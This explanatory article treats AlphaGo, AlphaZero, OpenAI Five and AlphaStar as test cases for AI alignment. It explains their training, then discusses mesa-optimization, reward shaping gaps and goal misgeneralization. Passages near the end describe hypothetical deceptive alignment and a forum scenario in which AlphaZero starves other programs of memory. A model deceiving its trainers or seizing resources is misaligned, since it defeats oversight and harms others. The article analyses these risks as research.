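# AlphaGo, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar as test systems for AI alignment

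## What were these systems, and how did they learn to win?

AlphaGo, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are game-playing programs that two AI companies, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, presented between 2016 and 2019. AlphaGo played Go, and AlphaZero applied a later form of the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, and AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a real-time war game. Each beat professional players or the strongest existing programs, and each acquired much of its skill by playing against copies or variants of itself.

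AI alignment is the study of whether an AI system pursues the ends its makers intended, and how anyone could tell. Much of the field is concerned with systems that work towards a goal over a long series of decisions. AlphaGo, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did roughly that, at a time when most machine learning went into narrower jobs such as labelling pictures, so they look like natural test cases. How good a test case each one is depends heavily on how it works. In the Go and chess programs, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, a neural network guides a hand-written search through possible moves, while in the two video-game programs the network chooses actions without a search.

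### Agents, rewards and self-play

DeepMind and OpenAI trained all four systems with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. An agent is a program that chooses actions step by step in an environment, in this case a game. The designers assign a number, called the reward, to what happens in the game, typically +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then makes the agent more likely to take actions that tend to bring more reward.

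Training changes a system's neural network, a large mathematical function that turns an input (say, a board position) into an output. It adjusts the network's weights, which are the millions of numbers in that function. For games, a policy network assigns a probability to each possible action, and a value network predicts the outcome of the game from the current position. These can be two separate networks or two outputs of a single one.

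The value prediction helps because the reward comes only at the end of the game. A game of Go lasts around 150 moves, and a single +1 for winning doesn't show which moves led to the win. If the predicted outcome jumps halfway through, the moves around that point may have decided the game.

Self-play means training an agent on games against current or earlier copies of itself. An agent learns little from always losing to much stronger opponents or beating much weaker ones. A copy of the agent is always about as strong as the agent, and it is available for millions of games.

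### One move by AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, is the simplest of DeepMind's Go programs to explain. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes one neural network with two outputs. The network takes in the 19 × 19 board as 17 layers: eight for the current player's stones over the last eight positions, eight for the opponent's, and one for the colour to move. The first output is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second is a value between −1 (a sure loss for the player to move) and +1 (a sure win).

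AlphaGo Zero uses the network's move probabilities as a starting point for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), rather than just playing the move with the highest probability. MCTS is a hand-written procedure that explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It builds a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. For every move *a* from a position *s*, it stores the network's prior probability P(s,a), the number of visits so far N(s,a), and the mean value Q(s,a) of the positions found beyond that move.

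The search then runs many simulations, each in three stages. It starts at the root and works down the tree, at every position taking the move with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from *s*, and *c* is a constant that sets the weight given to exploration. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has seldom tried. This second term shrinks as the search visits a move more often, so in the long run the choice depends on Q.

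When the path reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the network runs once on that position and outputs a value and prior probabilities for the moves from there. In the third stage, the backup, the search carries this value back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating its Q to the new average.

In a hypothetical example with three candidate moves, c = 1 and the search has made 16 visits from the root, so √N(s) = 4.

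| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | +0.10 | 0.60 × 4 / 11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | +0.20 | 0.30 × 4 / 6 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.10 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.10 |

The next simulation goes to B, although the network gave A twice the probability. Suppose it ends in a position worth +0.50 to the player who is choosing. B's total value rises from 1.00 over five visits to 1.50 over six, so its mean rises from 0.20 to 0.25, and B still has the highest score, at 0.43. If the new position had been worth −0.40, B's mean would have dropped to 0.10 and its score to 0.28, and the following simulation would have gone back to A. C's exploration term grows as the other moves are visited. If the mean values of A, B and C stay at 0.10, 0.25 and −0.10, C gets its second visit once the total number of visits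 passes about sixty.

Suppose the search stops at 100 visits, with 30 for A, 68 for B and 2 for C. The program then chooses a move with probability proportional to N(s,a) raised to the power 1/τ, where N(s,a) is the move's visit count and τ is the "temperature". At τ = 1, the probabilities are 30%, 68% and 2%. AlphaGo Zero uses this setting for the first 30 moves of each training game, to add variety. After that, τ is close to zero, so it plays the most visited move, B.

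The search has also produced a lesson. The network proposed 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10; the search, after looking further, arrived at 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02. DeepMind stored that second list, π, for every position of every training game, together with the eventual result *z*, +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the weights θ so as to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + k · ‖θ‖²

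where *v* and *p* are the network's own value and probabilities. The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network had put the root position at +0.12 and the player went on to win, that term is 0.77; after a loss it is 1.25. The second term measures the mismatch with the search: in the example it is 1.02, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.70 if the network's probabilities matched π exactly. The last term, with a small constant *k*, keeps the weights from growing large, which guards against memorising the training games.

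The better network then guides the next round of searches, which again improve on its proposals. In DeepMind's runs, each search ran 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds. The best network so far played 25,000 games per round, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games. In training games, the program also mixed random noise into the prior move probabilities at the root of each search, so that every legal move had some chance of being explored.

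Silver and colleagues measured how much of the program's strength came from the network and how much from the search, using the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The full program rated 5,185. The same network without any search, playing its most probable move, rated 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo's 3,144. So the network was already a strong player on its own, and search added more than 2,000 points. This division is awkward for anyone who wants to study goals and planning, because training produced the intuition that guides the search, but people wrote the ordinary code that visibly compares futures and picks the best.

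### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The first AlphaGo relied much more on human games. DeepMind trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts and then refined it by reinforcement learning. A separate value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. The search combined both networks with rollouts, in which a fast, crude policy plays the game out to the end. This version defeated the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger version, with larger networks and a value network trained on games played by the whole program, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. A third version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

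AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, hand-made input features and rollouts, and used one network instead of two. It started from random play and within 36 hours was stronger than the version that had played Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the time controls used in the Seoul match. A larger network, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

The 100–0 score against the older program reflects changes to the network architecture as well as the new training method. Some evidence suggests that human knowledge had been holding the program back. DeepMind trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network of the same size (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught player overtook it within a day. In a separate comparison of architectures on fixed data, a more modern type of network added over 600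 Elo points, and merging policy and value into one network added around another 600.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017 and published in *Science* a year later, took out what was still specific to Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list the changes:

- The value output predicts the expected result, with a draw counting as 0, where AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning a game without draws.
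- The program no longer exploits the symmetry of the board. A Go position means the same after a rotation, and a chess position does not.
- One network learns continually and always plays the training games itself, without the 55% test.
- The search settings are the same for all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise.

AlphaZero still uses some human knowledge. It has the exact rules of each game, which its search needs to compute the position that follows each move. The encoding of the board and moves also follows those rules.

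In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also won 60 games of Go and lost 40 against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Each side had one minute per move, and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had examined, so the chess score applies to Stockfish 8 under those settings. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that one method can be both general and strong. The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go.

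### OpenAI Five: a network without a search

Go and chess are well suited to search because the program sees the whole board, knows exactly what each move does, and has at most a few hundred moves to consider. Dota 2 lacks all three of these features. Each of the ten players controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy's base. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions, each from among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

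OpenAI Five uses a single large network that chooses actions directly. At each step, the network receives about 16,000 numbers from the game engine, such as the positions and health of visible units. It returns a probability for every action, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The network is an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), a standard recurrent design for sequences. It passes an internal memory from each step to the next, which lets it keep a record of an enemy who has just walked out of sight. Five copies with the same weights, each with its own memory, control the five heroes. No hand-written search compares continuations, so if OpenAI Five plans at all, it does so within the network, which has roughly 159 million weights.

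Without a search there is also no improved list of moves to learn from, and training has to work from results alone. OpenAI used a policy-gradient method. The agent plays, and for each action the training program compares the reward that followed with the reward the value output had predicted. The difference is the advantage, A. Training then moves the weights in the direction

A · ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. If things went better than predicted, A is positive and the action becomes more likely next time; if worse, less likely. OpenAI's variant, Proximal Policy Optimization, limits how far a single update can move the policy.

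This signal is much noisier than AlphaGo Zero's. A good action looks bad if the team lost the game through later mistakes, and only averaging over enormous numbers of games corrects for this. OpenAI used batches of one to three million time steps and trained the agent over ten months. It also used reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for intermediate events, such as gaining gold, to make learning easier. In self-play, the agent played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%.

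Rewards in the distant future also counted for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ shrinks each reward slightly for every step of delay, and OpenAI expressed this as a horizon H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. When Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, up to 6–12 minutes, it won more often against its earlier self. This is decent evidence that consequences thousands of steps away could shape behaviour through training, but it doesn't show whether the network represents those consequences in any way when it acts.

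On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened the agent to the public for four days, and it won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. The count includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some of them before play had properly begun. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, and it lost 42 games in total.

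However, OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the usual 117 heroes and without several items that let a player control multiple units at once. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and steered the courier that delivers purchases. The agent received all visible information at every step, while a human has to click around the map to find it. The victory over OG was still meaningful because OG played under the same restrictions on heroes and items, but the best professionals had built their skill on the full game. The method could also produce a stronger agent, since a second one that OpenAI trained from scratch on the final version of the set-up won over 98% of its games against the one that had beaten the champions.

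### AlphaStar and its league

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and loses when all their buildings are gone. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), which have different units and strategies. As in Dota 2, much of the map is hidden. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of possible actions at each step at about 10²⁶. Like OpenAI Five, AlphaStar is a recurrent network that acts without a search.

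Plain self-play from a random start fails in this game for two reasons. The first is that some good strategies are hard to discover. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units might do better with aircraft, but building them takes a long, exact sequence of steps, and flying them well takes a lot of practice. Its clumsy first attempts lose games, so trial and error steers it away from aircraft.

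DeepMind dealt with this by first training the network to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22% of the rankings. Imitation alone produced an agent that rated above 84% of human players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. To keep the agent near human play, DeepMind penalized it whenever its action probabilities drifted from those of the imitation agent and, in some games, gave it extra reward for following a build order sampled from a human game. In a simplified test version, agents without any human data reached an Elo rating of 149, agents that only imitated reached 936, and agents with the full combination reached 1,540. At least with these methods, agents needed human games to play StarCraft well, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned to play Go well without them.

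The second problem is that agents trained by self-play can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's announcement of the October results, explains this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that prefers rock meets a copy that learns to play paper, the next version switches to scissors, and eventually a version returns to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the agents don't improve overall. In the simplified test, agents trained by plain self-play won only 46% of games against their most difficult past version. Agents trained with a mix of self-play and DeepMind's method for choosing opponents won 71%.

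That method is part of what DeepMind called the league, a population of agents with different jobs:

- **Main agents**, one per race, train to beat everyone. They play themselves and also frozen past versions of all the agents in the league, with more games against the opponents that beat them most.
- **Main exploiters** play only against the current main agents. They need not be good at StarCraft in general; they look for a hole in the main agents' play, which the main agents then learn to close.
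- **League exploiters** look for weaknesses that the whole population shares.

If an agent beats opponent B with probability x, B's chance of selection is proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, with p above zero. At p = 1, an opponent that the agent beats half the time is selected five times as often as one it beats 90% of the time, and one it always beats is never selected. AlphaStar's final league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and stored almost 900 frozen players over 44 days of training. Adding the two types of exploiter raised the main agents' rating in the simplified test from 1,540 to 1,824.

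AlphaStar first appeared in public in January 2019. The technology site Packt Hub reported that it had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each, then lost a live game to MaNa. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that the ten wins were all shown as recordings. For the version it published in October, DeepMind restricted the agent to a movable camera view, like the one people use, and to at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

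This later version played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, and reached Grandmaster, the highest of its seven leagues, with all three races. Its rating put it above 99.8% of ranked players. In its last 30 games with each race, the final agent won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg, so it still lost almost one game in three against the strong opponents that the matchmaking system found for it.

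OpenAI had let the same teams return for days and try whatever they liked. AlphaStar's opponents, by contrast, did not know what they were facing and had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues state that their test does not directly measure how the agent would fare under repeated play. MaNa, who had advised DeepMind, praised the new version but said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

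## In what sense did these systems have goals, and which goals?

People use the word "goal" in at least three senses, and it isn't clear that any of these four systems had a goal in all three. Winning is the natural candidate, because DeepMind and OpenAI rewarded all four for winning and they won most of their games.

In the loosest sense, which concerns only behaviour, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict what it does is to assume that it has a goal. A weak Go player can't predict AlphaGo's next move, but can predict with some confidence that AlphaGo will win. In a stricter sense, a goal-directed system searches through possible futures, scores them and acts on the best one. In the strictest sense, the trained network itself must contain an objective that was produced by training and that it uses to pick actions. Alignment researchers worry most about objectives of this kind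 because nobody wrote them down and nobody can simply look them up.

| System | Does a goal predict its behaviour? | Does it search over outcomes? | Is there an objective inside the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes, winning | Yes, with a hand-written search | The value network scores positions for the search; anything beyond that is unknown |
| AlphaZero | Yes, winning or at least drawing | Yes, with a hand-written search | As for AlphaGo |
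| OpenAI Five | Yes, winning a reduced version of Dota 2 | Only when choosing heroes | Unknown |
| AlphaStar | Yes, though it lost more often | No | Unknown |

OpenAI Five explicitly searches for the best outcome only while the two teams take turns picking heroes, not during the 45 minutes of play that follow. OpenAI had trained an addition to the network that predicts the probability of winning. Berner and colleagues ran it on the opening frames of all 4,900,896 possible match-ups from the pool of 17 heroes. A separate program then picked heroes, assuming the opponent would make the best possible replies. In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the human team's first pick.

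### Optimizers, and optimizers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for learned objectives. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and can't be determined from its behaviour alone. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a way to do this.

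A neural network is trained by a learning algorithm that searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion, such as the expected reward, the base objective. If the trained network also performs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses in that search is its mesa-objective. (They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".) Many networks have no mesa-objective because they don't search. Every system has a behavioural objective, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from its actions, though for an object like a bottle cap that goal is only to behave as it does.

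Outer alignment is the match between what the designers intend and the base objective, and inner alignment is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Either can fail. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a failure of inner alignment with an imagined agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward, and the agent could learn either goal. It is then tested in a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. If it skilfully heads for the red objects, it has kept its abilities but learned a different goal. The test provides no evidence about its goal if it just wanders about, because it has then lost its abilities.

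Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of when training would produce a network that searches. Let P be the total amount of optimization that training can supply, measured in bits (one bit halves the set of candidate policies). The environment contains N situations, each of which needs its own policy. The trained network applies x bits of optimization itself whenever it meets a situation, and building a network that can do this costs the training process f(x) bits. Training spreads the remainder over all N situations, so each one receives

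(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search at run time takes 100 bits to build. With ten situations, a network that never searches gets 100 bits for each, while a network that uses all of P to build search gets only 10. With 1,000 situations, the figures are 1 and 10, so search works better. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a great deal, but it makes sense that stored rules of thumb would not be enough in a game with as many positions as Go. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a plain network that learned to play chess well would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally.

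By these criteria, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are better candidates for mesa-optimization than AlphaZero. Both are recurrent, so they can carry a half-finished calculation from one step to the next. AlphaStar also learned to predict human players, who plan, and Hubinger and colleagues think that modelling people may lead a network to learn a planning procedure. AlphaZero already has a search program, so its network would gain less from learning to search. This doesn't show that either OpenAI Five or AlphaStar was a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also warned that it would be hard to recognize without a precise definition of an optimizer and better methods for interpreting networks.

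### People wrote AlphaGo's search

AlphaGo and AlphaZero clearly meet the definition of an optimizer, since their tree search looks through continuations for moves that lead to high values. But DeepMind's programmers wrote that search, so its presence is no evidence about whether training produces goals by itself. Stockfish 8 is just as much an optimizer, and its programmers wrote both its search and its scoring of positions by hand.

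This objection is right about the search procedure, but less so about what the search maximizes. The search seldom reaches the end of a game, so it mostly relies on the output of the value network. That network is learned in training and, as Silver and colleagues point out, replaces the handcrafted evaluation of traditional programs. Hubinger and colleagues also describe this arrangement, in which people write the optimization and the learned part supplies only the objective. AlphaZero therefore has a learned objective in a fairly literal sense. If the value network overrates some type of position, the search will steer skilfully towards it. This objective is unusually easy to inspect because anyone with the weights can enter a position and read the network's evaluation.

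Removing the search lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, this gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though ratings this far apart are rough. But the network alone, run once per move, was still nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo. A good deal of purposeful-looking play is therefore possible without a search program that compares possible futures, and researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside some networks of this kind.

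### Does coherent behaviour imply a goal?

In 2018, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah criticised one version of the inference from a system's behaviour to its goal, an inference that is tempting when a system can look purposeful without a visible search. The argument he criticised was about highly capable AI in general.

That argument starts from inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap a cherry for a banana, and a third to swap an apple for a cherry. A trader can make all three swaps with it, leaving it with the same fruit and three pennies fewer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. One of the axioms rules out circular preferences like these. A very capable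 agent shouldn't lose money this way, so it should look like a maximizer of expected utility, and many people concluded that it would pursue goals.

Shah accepted the theorem but rejected the conclusion. Take any policy whatsoever, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns the maximum utility at every step, so it maximizes expected utility. The same is true of AlphaZero, a robot that only twitches, and a Go program that always plays on the first empty point of the board. Because this description fits every possible policy, it cannot imply that a policy has a goal. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

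Most of Shah's critics accepted the logic of the argument but disputed its importance. A forum reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that the argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the claim that coherence creates a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which is weaker than the claim Shah attacked. Another critic argued that reinforcement learning scores later outcomes, so it should weed out strategies that go round in circles, along with any strange utility function that favours them.

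Shah did not deny that people would probably build goal-directed agents. He also expected an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. He argued that these conclusions depend on facts about how people build and train AI, which the theorem does not provide.

We know that training rewarded the game-playing systems for results and that AlphaZero's search has an explicit objective. But Shah's construction shows that we still can't infer an objective inside the network from excellent play. It also suggests two conditions that would make the behavioural sense of "goal" less empty. A goal should be much shorter to state than a list of the system's actions, and it should predict what the system does in new situations. "AlphaZero wins at Go" meets both conditions. The function U(h, a) fails the first, because writing it out means writing out the entire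 policy.

Participants in the discussion of Shah's argument also debated whether a chess program could pursue its goal outside the board. One pointed out that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without, for example, shutting down other programs on the same computer to free up resources. Another replied that a tree search would never find such an action, because it covers only chess moves.

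A third participant described how AlphaZero might do it with chess moves alone. The search tree takes up memory. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system may shut down a program to free some up, and it doesn't always choose the program responsible. If the network learned to steer games towards positions that make the tree grow very fast, the operating system might shut down other programs, which would leave room for a larger tree and better play. Training would reinforce this behaviour, although the network has no information about the other programs.

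This possibility doesn't fit DeepMind's training runs well. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, so extra memory would not have made its search larger. In self-play, both sides use the same search, so a stronger one would help the opponent just as much. The participant who proposed the scenario conceded that the benefit might be only noise to AlphaZero, and thought the scenario more likely in a variant whose network directly controls how the search tree grows. The sceptic answered that a programmer could cap the memory, and that reading the source code would be more useful than theorems about utility.

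The narrowness of the games also makes these systems poor tests for deceptive alignment, the possibility that most concerned Hubinger and colleagues. A deceptively aligned network pursues the base objective during training only to avoid being modified, then pursues its own objective later. They list three conditions for this: the network's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, it must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. AlphaZero's inputs describe a board and OpenAI Five's describe a battle. Neither contains any information about training, and every game starts afresh. Deception is therefore hard to imagine in such a system, although the red-door kind of failure is possible.

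### Were they the most goal-directed learning systems of their time?

DeepMind's Atari agents came first, in 2013. The best known, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimated the future score each joystick action would bring and took the action with the highest estimate. It pursued points quite effectively in many games, but with its usual settings its time horizon was only about seven seconds, compared with three minutes or more for OpenAI Five. It did badly in games where the first points come only after a long series of correct actions.

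MuZero, which DeepMind presented in November 2019, arguably has a better claim to goal-directedness than AlphaZero because it learned more of what it uses to compare possible futures. It uses the same kind of search as AlphaZero, but searches with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and good moves instead of being given the rules of the game. People still wrote the search loop, as they did for AlphaZero. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go and also played Atari games.

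The case for saying that the language models of 2019 had goals is much weaker. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned to predict the next word of web pages, and its training did not reward it for any effects of its text. It could write about people with goals, and doing this well may require some model of goals. But an observer could not predict its writing by naming an outcome it would reach, as they could predict the end of a game by saying that AlphaZero would win.

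Hubinger and colleagues cited meta-learning, rather than any of these systems, as existing work that came close to producing mesa-optimizers. In meta-learning, a network trains on many different tasks until it can learn a new one without any change to its weights. The meta-learning systems they cited were far smaller and weaker than AlphaStar. There is good reason to call the game-playing agents the most goal-directed of their time in their behaviour, since it is hard to name another learning system of 2019 that pursued an outcome over so many steps against such strong opposition. But skill at a game is poor evidence of objectives inside the network, so the claim has much less support in that sense.

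### Winning at Go, or leading by eight points?

Even if a system has a goal, it may not be the one its designers intended. Pursuing other goals can earn nearly the same reward during training, as in the maze with the red doors.

AlphaGo Zero's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, regardless of the margin. Suppose the program is ahead and has two candidate moves. The safe one wins 95% of the time, by 3 points on average, and the greedy one wins 85% of the time, by 15 points on average. The expected rewards are 0.90 and 0.70, so the program should play the safe move, whereas a program that maximized its margin would play the greedy one. Such safe moves can look slack to human players.

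An experimenter could separate the two goals by collecting positions where the safest move is not the one that gains the most points, then recording AlphaGo's choices with and without the search. The full program's choices are fairly predictable, because the search follows a value estimate that DeepMind trained only on game results. The policy network alone is harder to predict. It learned to copy the search, and it could have picked up a habit such as defending when ahead without relying on any estimate of its winning chances. There seems to be no published test of this kind on AlphaGo's networks.

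An observer of AlphaGo Zero early in training might have inferred that its goal was to capture stones. Silver and colleagues describe a game from three hours into training in which the program plays greedily for captures, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and the survival of groups. The reward was the same throughout, and the early program may have played for captures only because it was bad at judging how to win.

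Changing the number of simulations could help tell these possibilities apart. When the search reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, so more search corrects the value network's errors. When the search stops earlier, more search only makes the program better at reaching positions that the value network overrates. Silver and colleagues report the change in style but don't use it to test what the network had learned to pursue.

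A cleaner test uses komi, the points White receives as compensation for moving second. DeepMind's Go programs trained with a komi of 7.5, so Black needed a lead of more than 7.5 points on the board to win. In every training game, "win as Black" and "lead by at least eight points as Black" therefore earned the same reward.

Suppose now that the komi is 0.5 and Black leads by 5 points on the board late in the game. Black is winning by 4.5 points, but would be losing by 2.5 at a komi of 7.5. AlphaGo Zero's network gives the same evaluation in both cases, because its input consists of the stones and the colour to move, not the komi. It would rate Black as losing, and the program might take unnecessary risks to catch up. The search would correct this only where it reached the end of the game and applied the right komi.

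This failure is weak evidence of a wrong goal, despite its resemblance to that of the agent that heads for red objects, because the network isn't told the komi. A person who had been told the wrong komi would make the same mistake. A fairer experiment would add komi to the network's inputs, train it on a range of values, and test it on values left out of training. A network that had learned to win in general should adjust its play, while one that had learned separate habits for each komi might not. KataGo, an open Go program from 2019, already takes komi as an input and trains on many values, but no one seems to have published a test on held-out values.

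### Winning at Dota 2, or collecting gold?

OpenAI Five has an outer alignment gap as well. Berner and colleagues state that their aim was to maximize the probability of beating human professionals, but that in practice they maximized a more detailed reward. Members of the team drew it up at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota 2, and later made only small adjustments. These are some of its terms:

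| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map (when assigned to another) | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

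The reward for a kill was −0.6 because a kill also brought so much gold and experience that OpenAI wanted to reduce the total reward. At the start of the game, the reward for destroying a barracks was larger than the reward for winning, but it shrank over time because OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes that had passed. After 40 minutes, a barracks was worth about 0.8, while a win was still worth 5. OpenAI also subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss.

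Another setting, which OpenAI called team spirit, determined how much the five heroes shared. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, that hero receives

(1 − τ) · ρ + τ · ρ̄

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, so that the average is 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and each of the others 0.06. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI began training at 0.3, so that each hero got a clear signal about its own fighting, and raised the value later. The agent's reward therefore changed during training from a fairly selfish one to one that favoured the whole team.

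Discounting distant rewards can also make gold count for more than winning. With a three-minute horizon, a win ten minutes away counts for only about 0.18 in discounted reward, while gaining 100 gold at the 20-minute mark gives about 0.22 immediately. OpenAI lengthened the horizon during training, and with a six-minute horizon the same win counts for about 0.94.

Reward shaping can leave the best policy unchanged. In one well-known method, designers choose a score Φ for every state of the game and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Apart from the discount, the agent loses on leaving a good state whatever it received on entering it, so it gains nothing by pursuing these extra rewards for their own sake. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on this method but say that its guarantees do not apply.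 They fail for the gold term, for example, because a hero who loses gold keeps the reward for having gained it.

OpenAI also tried removing the extra rewards. In a small-scale run that rewarded only winning and losing, with a horizon of one hour, the agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0 and OpenAI's simple scripted program scores about 100. The version that beat OG scored 254, after far more training. The agent from the small run was weak early in its games but had learned to coordinate fights late in them. So an agent can learn to play Dota 2 reasonably well from wins and losses alone, but much more slowly than with the extra rewards.

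This does not reveal what the finished OpenAI Five had learned to pursue. To find out, an experimenter could set up positions, familiar enough for the agent to play competently, where a hero can either finish off a nearly destroyed enemy base or collect a large amount of gold elsewhere. The agent trained only on results would serve as a comparison. If OpenAI Five went for the gold where the other agent ended the game, its behaviour would follow the shaped reward. If it ended the game at once, it might have learned to pursue something closer to what OpenAI intended than the shaped reward was. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any such test.

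### Winning at StarCraft, or playing like a human?

The published AlphaStar has a simpler reward for the result, which Vinyals and colleagues did not discount so that it would reflect the true goal of winning. But training also included terms that kept the agent near human play. In some training games, the agent received a description, z, of a human strategy to follow. It listed the order of the first 20 buildings and units, and which units, buildings and upgrades had appeared. Each type of extra reward for keeping close to z was active 25% of the time, while the penalty for departing from the imitation network applied throughout.

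These terms made AlphaStar stronger, although they could in principle make it stick to a human strategy when another would win more often. In DeepMind's simplified test, an agent trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning reached an Elo rating of 1,020. Adding the penalty raised this to 1,400, and adding the rewards for following z raised it to 1,540.

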